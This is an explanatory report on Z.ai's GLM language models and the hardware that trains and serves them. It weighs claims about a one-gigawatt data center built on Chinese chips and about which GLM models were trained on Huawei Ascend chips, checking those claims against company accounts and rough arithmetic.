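# Training and serving GLM models at Z.ai's gigawatt data center of Chinese chips

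## Who is Z.ai, and what does it take to train and serve a GLM model?

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of large language models. These models learn from large amounts of text to write prose and code and to operate other software. The company grew out of research at Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. Its shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese-made AI chips. Such a site is unusual because engineers wrote most AI software for chips from the American company Nvidia.

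Z.ai has a particular reason to look elsewhere, because the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The listing bars anyone, American or foreign, from supplying the company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules unless the department grants a license. Those rules also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology.

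Washington had restricted H100 sales to all Chinese buyers since 2022, so the listing mainly extended the license requirement to weaker chips. Tom's Hardware therefore simplifies a little when it says the listing cut Z.ai off from Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. The listing did not require Z.ai to scrap Nvidia chips it already owned, and how far it restricts renting computing time is less clear. It explains why Z.ai would want Chinese chips, but it doesn't show that the company has stopped using Nvidia's.

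### The GLM models

The large GLM models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are divided among many sub-networks called experts. The model uses only a few experts to process each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the amount of arithmetic depends largely on the number of active parameters, those used for a given token.

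| Model | Date in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | January | – | – | Generates images |
| GLM-5 | February 11 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Twice the size of GLM-4.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 754 billion | 40 billion | More post-training of GLM-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 753 billion | 40 billion | Context of one million tokens |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | 753 billion | 40 billion | More post-training of GLM-5.2's base |
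| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 26 | 320 billion | 18 billion | Smaller and cheaper; accepts images and video |
| GLM-5.3-FlashX | By September 18 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.4 | November 23 | 750 billion | – | Runs some layers twice |

The dates for GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from two model profiles by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, *GLM-5.1* and *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) gives the date for GLM-5.1, and Z.ai's own release list, *New Released* (2026), gives the date for GLM-5.3-Flash. There is little on GLM-5.3-FlashX beyond its name, which appears in 漆's news roundup *AI进化速递丨智谱推出GLM-5.3-FlashX* (2026).

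Z.ai's headline figure for the family is 744 billion parameters, while SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion in the published GLM-5.2 files. The difference is probably an extra layer in those files that drafts tokens ahead of time. At the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, the experts in one such layer hold about 9.7 billion parameters, which is roughly the gap. The active parameter count is a little less certain. Z.ai gave 40 billion for GLM-5, and the education company DeepLearning.AI repeats it for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 in *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, but SemiAnalysis found no such statement from Z.ai for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

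GLM-5.4 departs from the earlier design by running a group of its layers more than once on each token with the same weights. Z.ai says this gives "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The model therefore does more arithmetic per token without needing more memory for its weights. Z.ai compares it to models of two to three trillion parameters, but published no benchmark scores for it at release (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Z.ai's management expected to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December, according to a short item from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*).

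### Accelerators, kernels and CUDA

Running a language model means repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip built for this. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a few dozen versatile cores. The units need a constant supply of numbers, so manufacturers package the chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor and connected to it by very many wires. Two properties of HBM matter throughout this subject: its capacity, in gigabytes, and its bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from it per second.

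A kernel is the software that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. A good kernel is closely tailored to the chip, because the programmer has to arrange the work so that data arrive just as the arithmetic units become free. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, includes a compiler and large libraries of finished kernels. Huawei's Ascend accelerators cannot run CUDA code unmodified. Huawei supplies a counterpart to CUDA for them, called CANN.

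Developers usually do at least part of the training in 16-bit numbers, and often convert the finished model to 8-bit numbers, a step called quantization. This halves the memory needed for the weights and, on most accelerators, doubles the speed of arithmetic. The speedup depends on the chip, which may handle 8-bit integers (INT8) directly but not 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8).

### From training data to a finished model

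*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by researchers at Z.ai and Tsinghua, describes pre-training the model on a corpus of 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning material given priority early on. For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. A later stage, mid-training, lengthened the context (the text the model can take in at once) from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens and brought the total number of training tokens to 28.5 trillion.

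A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at six operations per active parameter per token. For GLM-5 that gives

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

leaving out some of the work of attention, the mechanism by which the model relates tokens to one another. A single H100 at its theoretical peak would need more than 200 years. The work has to be spread over thousands of chips, and this is where networking comes in.

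Engineers split the job in several ways at once. They place different experts on different chips, so a token's intermediate results must travel to the chosen experts and back. In each of 75 of its 78 layers, GLM-5.2 picks eight of 256 experts for each token, according to SemiAnalysis. Engineers also run copies of the model on different batches of text, and the copies must combine their corrections before the next step can start. One slow link or failed chip can therefore hold up the whole cluster. The GLM-5 team reduced the number of layers to 80 to limit the traffic between experts.

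Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. After fine-tuning GLM-5 on example answers, the team used three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks (which take many steps with software tools), and then on general use. In each round, the model produces rollouts, which are answers or chains of actions, and the software scores them and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Because producing a rollout is the same job as answering a user, post-training needs chips that are good at both training and serving. Some rollouts take far longer than others, so Z.ai built a system that runs generation and training separately to leave fewer chips idle.

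Z.ai can release a new GLM version without a new pre-training run. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. In Z.ai's own runs, the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. A claim that a certain chip "trained" GLM-5.3 may therefore refer only to post-training.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a programmer asks GLM-5.2 to fix a bug in 100,000 tokens of code. An inference engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model, first passes the whole prompt through the network, a step called prefill. For each token, the model computes intermediate results that later tokens will need, and the engine stores them in the KV cache. In the next step, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt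 again for each new token.

The two phases strain a chip in opposite ways. Rough figures for the Ascend 910C, the Huawei chip that comes up most often in this field, show why. *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, an analysis by the software blogger Alderson, estimates that the 910C performs about 1,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads about three terabytes a second from memory. For simplicity, this example assumes that one such chip could hold all of GLM-5.2 in 8-bit form, which it can't in practice. Each token needs about two operations per active parameter, or about 80 billion operations.

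- **Prefill of 100,000 tokens:** about 5 seconds of arithmetic. Reading all 753 gigabytes of weights once takes about a quarter of a second, and that one reading serves every token in the prompt.
- **Decode of one token:** about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading the 40 gigabytes of active weights takes about 13 milliseconds.

So in prefill the chip is busy calculating, while in decode for a single user it spends nearly all its time fetching numbers. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the weights once and use them to generate a token for each of many users. This helps less in a mixture of experts than in other models, since different users' tokens use different experts. Each user also needs a KV cache, which has to fit in the same memory as the weights.

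GLM-5 compresses its cache to 576 values per token per layer, compared with 2,048 in the alternative the team tested. Over GLM-5.2's 78 layers, at two bytes a value, the cache takes up about 90 kilobytes per token. The programmer's 100,000 tokens therefore need 9 gigabytes, and a full context of one million tokens needs about 94, close to the entire memory of a 910C by Alderson's estimate. The caches for a hundred users with 100,000 tokens each would take up more memory than the model's 8-bit weights. GLM-5's sparse attention picks out the most relevant earlier tokens for each new one, which reduces how much of the cache the chip has to read at each step, but the rest still has to be stored.

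Designers have some ways around the decode limit. GLM-5 can draft several tokens ahead and check them in one pass. In the team's tests with four drafting steps, each pass yielded 2.76 tokens on average. The team also changed the model's attention heads (parallel units of attention). The Chinese developer DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads in one of its models to suit Nvidia's H800, and the GLM-5 team judged this choice wrong for other chips. They used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept the amount of computation in training the same but reduced it in decode.

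Z.ai says on its product page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, that the Chinese chips serving the model are "primarily constrained by memory capacity and bandwidth", especially with contexts of up to a million tokens.

### How the chips compare

Firm figures for the Chinese chips are scarce. In the table below, "est." marks Alderson's estimates, or figures calculated from them, and he advises taking the exact numbers "with a pinch of salt". "Announced" marks figures from Huawei's September 2025 roadmap, which the finished products may not match. The H100 and B200 rows give Nvidia's published specifications. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second.

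| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Formats below 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 (est.) | 96 (est.) | 3 (est.) | 600 (est.) | INT8; no native FP8 |
| Ascend 950PR | Little change (est.) | 128 (announced) | 1.6 (announced) | – | Adds FP8 |
| Ascend 950DT | Little change (est.) | 144 (announced) | 4 (announced) | – | Adds FP8 |
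| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | INT8, FP8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 | 180 | 8 | 1,000 | INT8, FP8, FP4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – (35 in 4-bit, est.) | 288 (est.) | 22 (est.) | 2,000 (est.) | FP8, FP4 |

Sources disagree on whether the 910C has 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's engineers have said 128, in two halves of 64, and they are probably right. Eight chips with 96 gigabytes each could just hold GLM-5.2's 8-bit weights, leaving about 15 gigabytes in total for all users' caches. Eight with 128 gigabytes each would leave about 270.

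The peak arithmetic figures in the table suggest that the 910C has about 80% of the performance of the H100, a 2022 design, and the two chips have similar bandwidth. The 910C's actual performance seems to be lower. A Council on Foreign Relations report, cited by Tom's Hardware, puts it at roughly 60% of an H100 in inference. The 910C is much further behind Nvidia's current chips, and Rubin has about seven times its bandwidth.

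Huawei has two 950 chips, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. According to Alderson, they are nearly the same product, but the 950PR has slower memory. Export controls have made fast memory hard for Chinese firms to obtain, and prefill depends on it much less than decode does, so it is sensible to reserve it for the decode chip.

Huawei is also not the only possible supplier. The GLM-5 team reports adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei's Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin (which began as Baidu's chip unit), MetaX and Enflame. The work they describe covers software from kernels to inference frameworks, so it is evidence that GLM-5 can run on these chips, but it provides little evidence about training on them. Z.ai has not named the maker of the chips that serve GLM-5.3-Flash. Alderson assumes it is Huawei because no other supplier seems plausible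 at that scale, but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this.

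## What is known about the gigawatt data center?

Public knowledge of the site goes back almost entirely to one article, which Bloomberg published on July 20, 2026. Bloomberg attributed its account to a single person familiar with the matter, whom it did not name. The fullest retelling, 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), comes from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. According to that retelling, Bloomberg reported that:

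- Z.ai has finished building the data center.
- It has begun to operate part of it.
- All the chips there are Chinese-made.
- The site has a capacity of one gigawatt, enough to power about 750,000 homes at any moment.
- Its purpose is to help Z.ai develop its GLM models.
- Z.ai has now built or operates several computing clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips.

*Z.AI Completes Giant Data Center With Chinese Chips to Train AI*, on the news aggregator AInauten, reproduces Bloomberg's opening sentence, which describes a data center that "houses only Chinese-made chips". Bloomberg seems to mean that at least some chips are already in place.

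The source did not give the site's location, cost, construction timeline or chip supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). Neither retelling gives the number of chips at the site or the share of the gigawatt in use, so partial operation could mean anything from one hall to most of the campus. Tom's Hardware thinks the supplier is probably Huawei, because Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. That is a reasonable guess, but the GLM-5 team has adapted its model to seven Chinese chip platforms, and a site this large could hold chips from more than one of them.

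Bloomberg's source did not place the clusters at the gigawatt site, and "built or operates" could also cover clusters that Z.ai rents. Other outlets disagree about where the clusters are. TechNode and ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026) treat them as an addition to the new site. A short item on a Chinese financial site, 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), puts at least 10,000 chips at the site. The longer retellings don't include that number, and the item looks like a garbled version of the sentence about clusters.

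Some outlets also stretched the anonymous claim that the gigawatt site uses only Chinese chips. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* and the headline in Tom's Hardware say the clusters have no Nvidia chips either, but in 凤凰网科技's version, the source gave only the clusters' size. It is therefore unclear whether the claim covers anything Z.ai runs besides the gigawatt site.

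### Other reports and Z.ai's response

Several outlets followed within a day, some with their own sources. In the South China Morning Post, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) cited "people familiar with the matter" who described a finished one-gigawatt center that Z.ai will use to "train and deploy" GLM models. Bloomberg had mentioned only development, not deployment. The same people said that Z.ai had bought XCore Sigma, which makes software for running AI on chips from different vendors.

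The Chinese financial outlets STAR Market Daily and Yicai also reported the data center and the purchase together on July 21. 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购* relays the STAR Market Daily report, in which insiders describe the site as a source of computing power for large-scale training. 华尔街见闻's *智谱股价一度涨19%，落地1GW级算力数据中心建设，全部采用国产AI芯片* relays the Yicai report.

These reports provide less confirmation than their number suggests, because the two Chinese items probably drew on the same text or briefing. They describe the site in almost the same words, including the phrase "1GW-class". If the briefing came from Z.ai or people close to it, it would amount to indirect confirmation by the company, but not an independent check. The timing also calls for some caution. Z.ai's shares had lost more than 40% in about a week, and on July 21 they rose 37% to HK$1,219, so anyone with a stake in the company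 had a motive to talk up its computing power.

Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web, and had not answered the South China Morning Post when Chang's article appeared. On August 31, the company published its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). In the business review, Z.ai describes a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips that serves its models, but it doesn't give the cluster's location or mention a gigawatt site.

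On the earnings call that day, the board secretary, Xiao Lei, said that Z.ai gets its computing power from its own clusters, leasing and purchased services, and uses it for every stage of training and for serving. According to Yicai's account of the call, in 东方财富网's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026), Xiao also argued that counting chips is a poor way to measure supply. Z.ai cares more about "effective" computing power, meaning installed capacity that it can schedule reliably, run for long periods and turn into useful tokens. A figure of one gigawatt is an even less direct measure of this than a chip count, because it describes only how much electricity a site can use.

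### Who owns the capacity?

Reports that Z.ai "built" the data center give the impression that Z.ai paid for it. The company's accounts make that very unlikely.

A gigawatt site full of chips would cost tens of billions of dollars. One yardstick is an operating Alibaba site in Hebei province. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has 169 megawatts of IT power (the power for computing equipment, without cooling) and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, as set out in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). At the same rate, a gigawatt would cost

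$6.4 billion ÷ 169 MW × 1,000 MW ≈ $38 billion.

This is a rough guide to the cost, because Epoch AI thinks the Alibaba site uses Nvidia H20 chips, and Chinese chips may be cheaper or more expensive. The cost would also be somewhat lower if the gigawatt at Z.ai's site includes cooling.

Z.ai spent roughly $70 million on all its long-term assets over the 18 months to June 2026, less than 0.2% of the estimated cost of a full site. Its capital spending in 2025 was RMB74.7 million, down 83.8% from the year before, after a change in how Z.ai obtains computing power, according to an automated summary of its results, Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*. In the first half of 2026, capital spending was RMB390.6 million, or about $58 million, most of which went toward buying a company called Beijing Hongzuan Technology Development for up to RMB360.5 million.

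Z.ai could not have afforded even a small site on that budget. Kaohoon International's *China Unicom Powers Xining Data Center with Alibaba's Domestic AI Chips* describes a $390 million data center in Xining where China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator, had installed nearly 23,000 Chinese chips by September 2025. The data center cost more than five times what Z.ai spent over the 18 months.

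Z.ai also reported that at the end of June, three weeks before the Bloomberg article, it had no outstanding capital commitments, such as equipment ordered but not yet paid for. It reported no major investment in a joint venture or associated company that might have built the site on its behalf, and no specific plans as of August 31 to buy major capital assets.

Z.ai raised a large sum in July by selling new shares. *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), issued under the company's earlier English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, announced a sale of up to 19.78 million shares for about HK$31.4 billion, or $4 billion. The company expected to complete the sale on July 13, a week before Bloomberg reported that the data center was finished. The intended uses include "the procurement or leasing of cloud computing services" and the repayment of related loans, so some of the money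 may have gone toward computing power that Z.ai had already arranged. At Epoch AI's rate, the full amount would cover only about a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt site, and the company also plans to spend some of it on research, acquisitions and daily operations.

Z.ai's accounts are consistent with a company that mostly rents its computing power. Its cost of sales rose from RMB95.5 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB702.3 million a year later, which it attributes mainly to fees for computing services. Its lease liabilities, which are future rent recorded as debt, fell from RMB545.1 million to RMB379.4 million over the first half of 2026. That decline doesn't rule out a large lease on the new site. Under international accounting rules, a company records a lease only once it can use the asset, so a lease that began in July would not appear in June's figures. A contract for computing services,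 in which the supplier keeps control of the hardware, doesn't count as a lease.

Most likely, another organization owns the buildings and most of the chips, and Z.ai pays to use them. The owner could be a cloud provider, a telecom operator or an investor with local government backing, but none of the reports names one. The Next Web's claim that Z.ai is betting on "owning the hardware" seems inconsistent with these figures.

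If Z.ai rents the site, it may have to share it with other tenants. Z.ai would also struggle to pay for the whole site. $38 billion spread over five years is $7.6 billion a year before electricity, while people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Z.ai was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue.

### How many chips would fill a gigawatt?

A data center uses much more electricity per chip than the chip's own rating. Alderson estimates 600 watts for the Ascend 910C, but the site also powers the network, the cooling and the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators, and it loses some power in conversion. The calculation below assumes a total of 1.5 kilowatts per chip because no measurement from Z.ai's site has been published.

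Epoch AI's figures for the Alibaba site offer a rough check on that assumption. Epoch AI puts the site's computing power at 32,000 H100 equivalents. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic, so Alibaba would need some 210,000 H20s. Dividing 169 megawatts among them gives 0.8 kilowatts each, twice the H20's rated 400 watts. If the same ratio holds for the 910C, each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts of IT power, and cooling could bring the total to around 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI infers computing power from electrical power and chip efficiency, so this check depends on its model of Nvidia servers, not on measurements of an Ascend cluster.

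At 1.5 kilowatts per chip,

10,000 chips × 1.5 kW = 15 MW, or 1.5% of a gigawatt,

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 670,000 chips for a full site.

Five of the clusters in Bloomberg's report, at their minimum size of 10,000 chips each, would use only 7.5% of the data center's power.

The next table shows how the result changes with the assumption. The last column compares a full site with Huawei's total AI chip shipments in 2025, which Tom's Hardware puts at about 812,000.

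| Power per chip, all included | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chips for one gigawatt | Share of Huawei's 2025 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kW | 12 MW | 120 MW | 833,000 | 103% |
| 1.5 kW | 15 MW | 150 MW | 667,000 | 82% |
| 2.0 kW | 20 MW | 200 MW | 500,000 | 62% |

The 1.2-kilowatt row applies if "one gigawatt" means IT power alone, but the figure could also mean the grid connection or the planned size of the whole campus. Bloomberg's source doesn't seem to have specified which, and the Chinese outlets' "1GW-class" is even vaguer.

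### Could Chinese chipmakers have filled it?

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a full site would have needed about four-fifths of all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. Z.ai had until July 2026, and if Huawei kept up its 2025 pace and shipped another 406,000 chips in the first half of 2026, the site would still have taken more than half of 18 months' output. Huawei has many other customers, and its total may include weaker chips than the 910C. Other Chinese suppliers could supply some of the chips, but they face some of the same bottlenecks.

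Chip manufacturing is one bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running its most advanced stable process, roughly 7-nanometer, at more than 93% of capacity. That leaves little room for a large extra order. Until SMIC adds production lines, making more chips for one customer would mostly mean making fewer for others.

Tom's Hardware reports that scarce domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can assemble. Spare processors from SMIC can't make up for the shortage, because an accelerator is unusable without its memory.

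Demand for the finished chips is also very high. The day before the Bloomberg article, Z.ai's rival Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers to save computing power for existing ones. The Chinese government is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers. At Epoch AI's rate, a full gigawatt site would cost about an eighth of that budget.

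These shortages haven't stopped Chinese companies from developing new models. Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a major AI conference in Shanghai, describes the scarcity of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese labs still want more high-end chips, but they have reorganized their work around the shortage. It is therefore quite believable that the site is partly filled, and much less likely that it is full.

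Z.ai's own numbers are also far below 670,000. If its serving cluster holds 100,000 chips, its five other clusters hold 10,000 each, and all of them are at the new site, they would draw 225 megawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity. This estimate could be too low, because both chip counts are minimums and the site may hold chips that Z.ai has not mentioned, or far too high, because some or all of the clusters may be elsewhere. The site was probably using well under half of its gigawatt in mid-2026, and perhaps only a few percent. Tom's Hardware similarly concludes that China can construct a gigawatt data center much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

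## Which GLM models were trained on Chinese chips?

GLM-Image, a small image generator, is the only GLM model that Z.ai is known to have said it trained on Chinese chips. Many articles make the same claim about the large language models GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, but the most repeated versions cite no Z.ai document. Details in Z.ai's technical report suggest that the team used Nvidia chips for at least some of its work on GLM-5.

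### GLM-Image

Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image on Huawei's Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training neural networks, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). The company said that nobody in China had trained a leading multimodal model on domestic hardware before. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model* (2026) explains that the servers combine Ascend accelerators with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Each server holds eight 910B accelerators, which came before the 910C.

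GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters in two parts. A 9-billion-parameter network lays out the picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes a sentence, and a 7-billion-parameter decoder turns those tokens into an image. Z.ai built the first part from GLM-4-9B, a language model it had released in 2025, and the announcement doesn't cover the chips used to train that older model.

Z.ai did not disclose how many servers it used or how long the training took, so outsiders can't calculate how efficiently the chips worked. The job could have been fairly small. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the corrections and the optimizer's running records. That gives

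16 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 256 GB for GLM-Image,

744 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 12,000 GB for GLM-5.

One Atlas server has 512 gigabytes of accelerator memory, enough to hold a full copy of GLM-Image in training. Training GLM-5 would fill the memory of nearly 190 chips of the kind in that server, not counting intermediate results. Z.ai surely used more than one server for GLM-Image, but each could have worked on its own copy of the model, which strains the network much less than spreading hundreds of experts across many machines.

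The announcement is good evidence that GLM-Image was trained on Chinese chips, since it comes from the company, specifies the server and software, and isn't contradicted by anything known about the model. But it is only weak evidence about how the language models were trained. In January, the South China Morning Post cited a person familiar with the matter as saying it was still undetermined whether Ascend chips could train Z.ai's flagship models, including the then-upcoming GLM-5.

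### How GLM-5 came to be "trained on Huawei"

Z.ai released GLM-5 a few weeks later, on February 11. That day, Reuters reported, citing a company statement, that the model was "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. This wording is confusing because "developed" suggests training, while "inference" means running a finished model. Z.ai's launch post more clearly describes "deploying" GLM-5 on non-Nvidia chips, which means running it.

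Stronger claims soon appeared. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, cites Reuters for the claim that Z.ai trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore and without any Nvidia hardware. The Reuters story about the release contains none of this. The Hugging Face article adds that Z.ai hasn't confirmed the claim. AI-Radar's *GLM-5 addestramento completo su hardware Huawei MindSpore* reports it as a rumor.

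The marketing agency Digital Applied pointed out at the time that Reuters had written "for inference", and that Z.ai had announced Ascend training for GLM-Image but not for GLM-5. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, listed the training claim among its open questions on February 16.

By February 22, the blog Intelligibberish had added a number to the claim, stating as fact in a post also titled *GLM-5* that Z.ai had trained the model on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips. The post lists 44 billion active parameters for GLM-5, but Z.ai's figure is 40 billion, so the writer was probably not working from Z.ai's documents. In June, Tom's Hardware attributed the claims about the 100,000 chips, MindSpore and the absence of Nvidia hardware to Z.ai itself and extended them to the whole GLM-5 family, but it did not identify a document or a spokesperson.

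So over four months the claim became more specific and was attributed more firmly, without any visible new evidence. Z.ai may have told a journalist something like this, but none of these articles quotes the company saying it. The MindSpore detail could have come from the GLM-Image announcement, which described the same combination of hardware and software a month earlier. The origin of the 100,000 figure is unknown. It doesn't come from Z.ai's cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, which the company disclosed only in August and described as serving its models.

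Simple arithmetic can't rule out the number, but it does make it look odd. GLM-5's training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A 910B has roughly half the arithmetic of a 910C, or about 0.4 PFLOP/s. If the software turned 30% of that into useful work, 100,000 chips would need

6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 570,000 seconds,

which is less than a week. A cluster of 10,000 would finish in a little over two months, a more usual length for a large training run. A company can use a very large cluster briefly, or count chips that it used for experiments and other models, but GLM-5 did not require 100,000 chips.

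### What the GLM-5 technical report reveals

The chapter on Chinese chips in the technical report *GLM-5* is about deployment. It describes how engineers compressed the finished model to fit on one Ascend server, wrote kernels for it and adapted two inference engines. The sections on training infrastructure describe ways to save memory and spread the work over many chips, but never identify the chip, so everything below is inferred from incidental details.

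The most telling detail is a failure during reinforcement learning. In GLM-5's sparse attention, a small component called the indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. During this training, the inference engine generates a rollout, then the training engine recomputes the probability of each token in it and uses these probabilities to adjust the model. If the two engines select different earlier tokens, they are in effect running slightly different models, and the adjustments go wrong.

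The team found that the CUDA code for the selection step in SGLang, an inference engine, could give different results for the same input. When they used this or other non-deterministic versions in reinforcement learning, the model's performance collapsed after only a few training steps. They switched to a slower but deterministic function from PyTorch, a widely used AI framework.

To learn this, somebody had to run CUDA code while training the model, or at least a model with the same kind of attention. Ascend chips can't run unmodified CUDA code. Nvidia chips are the simplest explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove that the team used them, because some other Chinese chipmakers offer tools that translate CUDA code for their own hardware.

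The PyTorch function also counts against the claim that Z.ai used MindSpore. Z.ai did its post-training with slime, its own reinforcement learning software, which SemiAnalysis describes as using Megatron for training and SGLang for rollouts. Megatron is an Nvidia training library built on PyTorch. Huawei has adapted both PyTorch and Megatron to Ascend, so the choice of software doesn't settle which chips Z.ai used. But it makes the Intelligibberish post's claim that Z.ai trained "the entire model" in MindSpore hard to believe.

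The team also generated rollouts in FP8 to make them faster, and the Ascend 910B and 910C don't natively support that number format. When the same team describes running GLM-5 on Ascend, it uses 8-bit and 4-bit integers. An Ascend chip could store weights in FP8 and convert them before each calculation, but this would only save memory, not speed up the arithmetic. So the rollouts probably ran on other chips. Nvidia's H100 and related Nvidia chips are obvious candidates, although some newer Chinese chips from makers other than Huawei also support FP8.

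Other details are weak evidence of which chips were used. The report applies "GPU" to Chinese chips too, as in "Chinese GPU ecosystems", so its repeated mentions of "GPU" utilization and idle time don't necessarily refer to Nvidia hardware. One rollout setup spreads the model over 64 accelerators in eight machines, but a standard Nvidia server and an Atlas 800T A2 both hold eight accelerators.

Two design choices show that the team had Chinese chips in mind from early on. It rejected an attention layout that DeepSeek had tuned to Nvidia's H800. During fine-tuning, it also trained GLM-5 to tolerate 4-bit weights, the precision it later used for the model's experts on Ascend. Both choices make sense even if Z.ai planned only to serve the model on Chinese chips, not to train it on them.

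The clearest clues all come from reinforcement learning. Pre-training used most of the 28.5 trillion tokens, and Z.ai could have done it on Huawei's Ascend chips and the rest of the training on Nvidia chips. But Z.ai publicized GLM-Image heavily, and it would probably have announced pre-training a 744-billion-parameter model on Huawei chips too, since that would have been a much bigger achievement.

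Z.ai's silence about its training chips doesn't settle the question, because a company on the US Entity List has reasons to avoid the subject whichever chips it used. The company was more open in 2022, when it and Tsinghua researchers disclosed that they had trained GLM-130B, an ancestor of the current models, on 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100 chips each. Z.ai probably used Nvidia chips for at least part of GLM-5's reinforcement learning, and there is no good evidence that it used Ascend chips for pre-training.

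### GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2

The only statement about which chips trained GLM-5.1 is the one in Tom's Hardware about the whole GLM-5 family. SemiAnalysis describes GLM-5.1 as a point release on GLM-5's architecture, and Z.ai credits its gains to more post-training, so the chips that pre-trained GLM-5 also did most of the training computation behind GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.2 is the model most often described as trained without Nvidia hardware. Hong, writing for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, reports that Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.2 using only Ascend accelerators and no Nvidia hardware. Hong's article draws on the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt and doesn't quote the statement or say where Z.ai made it. Tom's Hardware is inconsistent within one article. It first writes that Z.ai "purportedly" trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend, then attributes a similar claim about the GLM-5 family to Z.ai.

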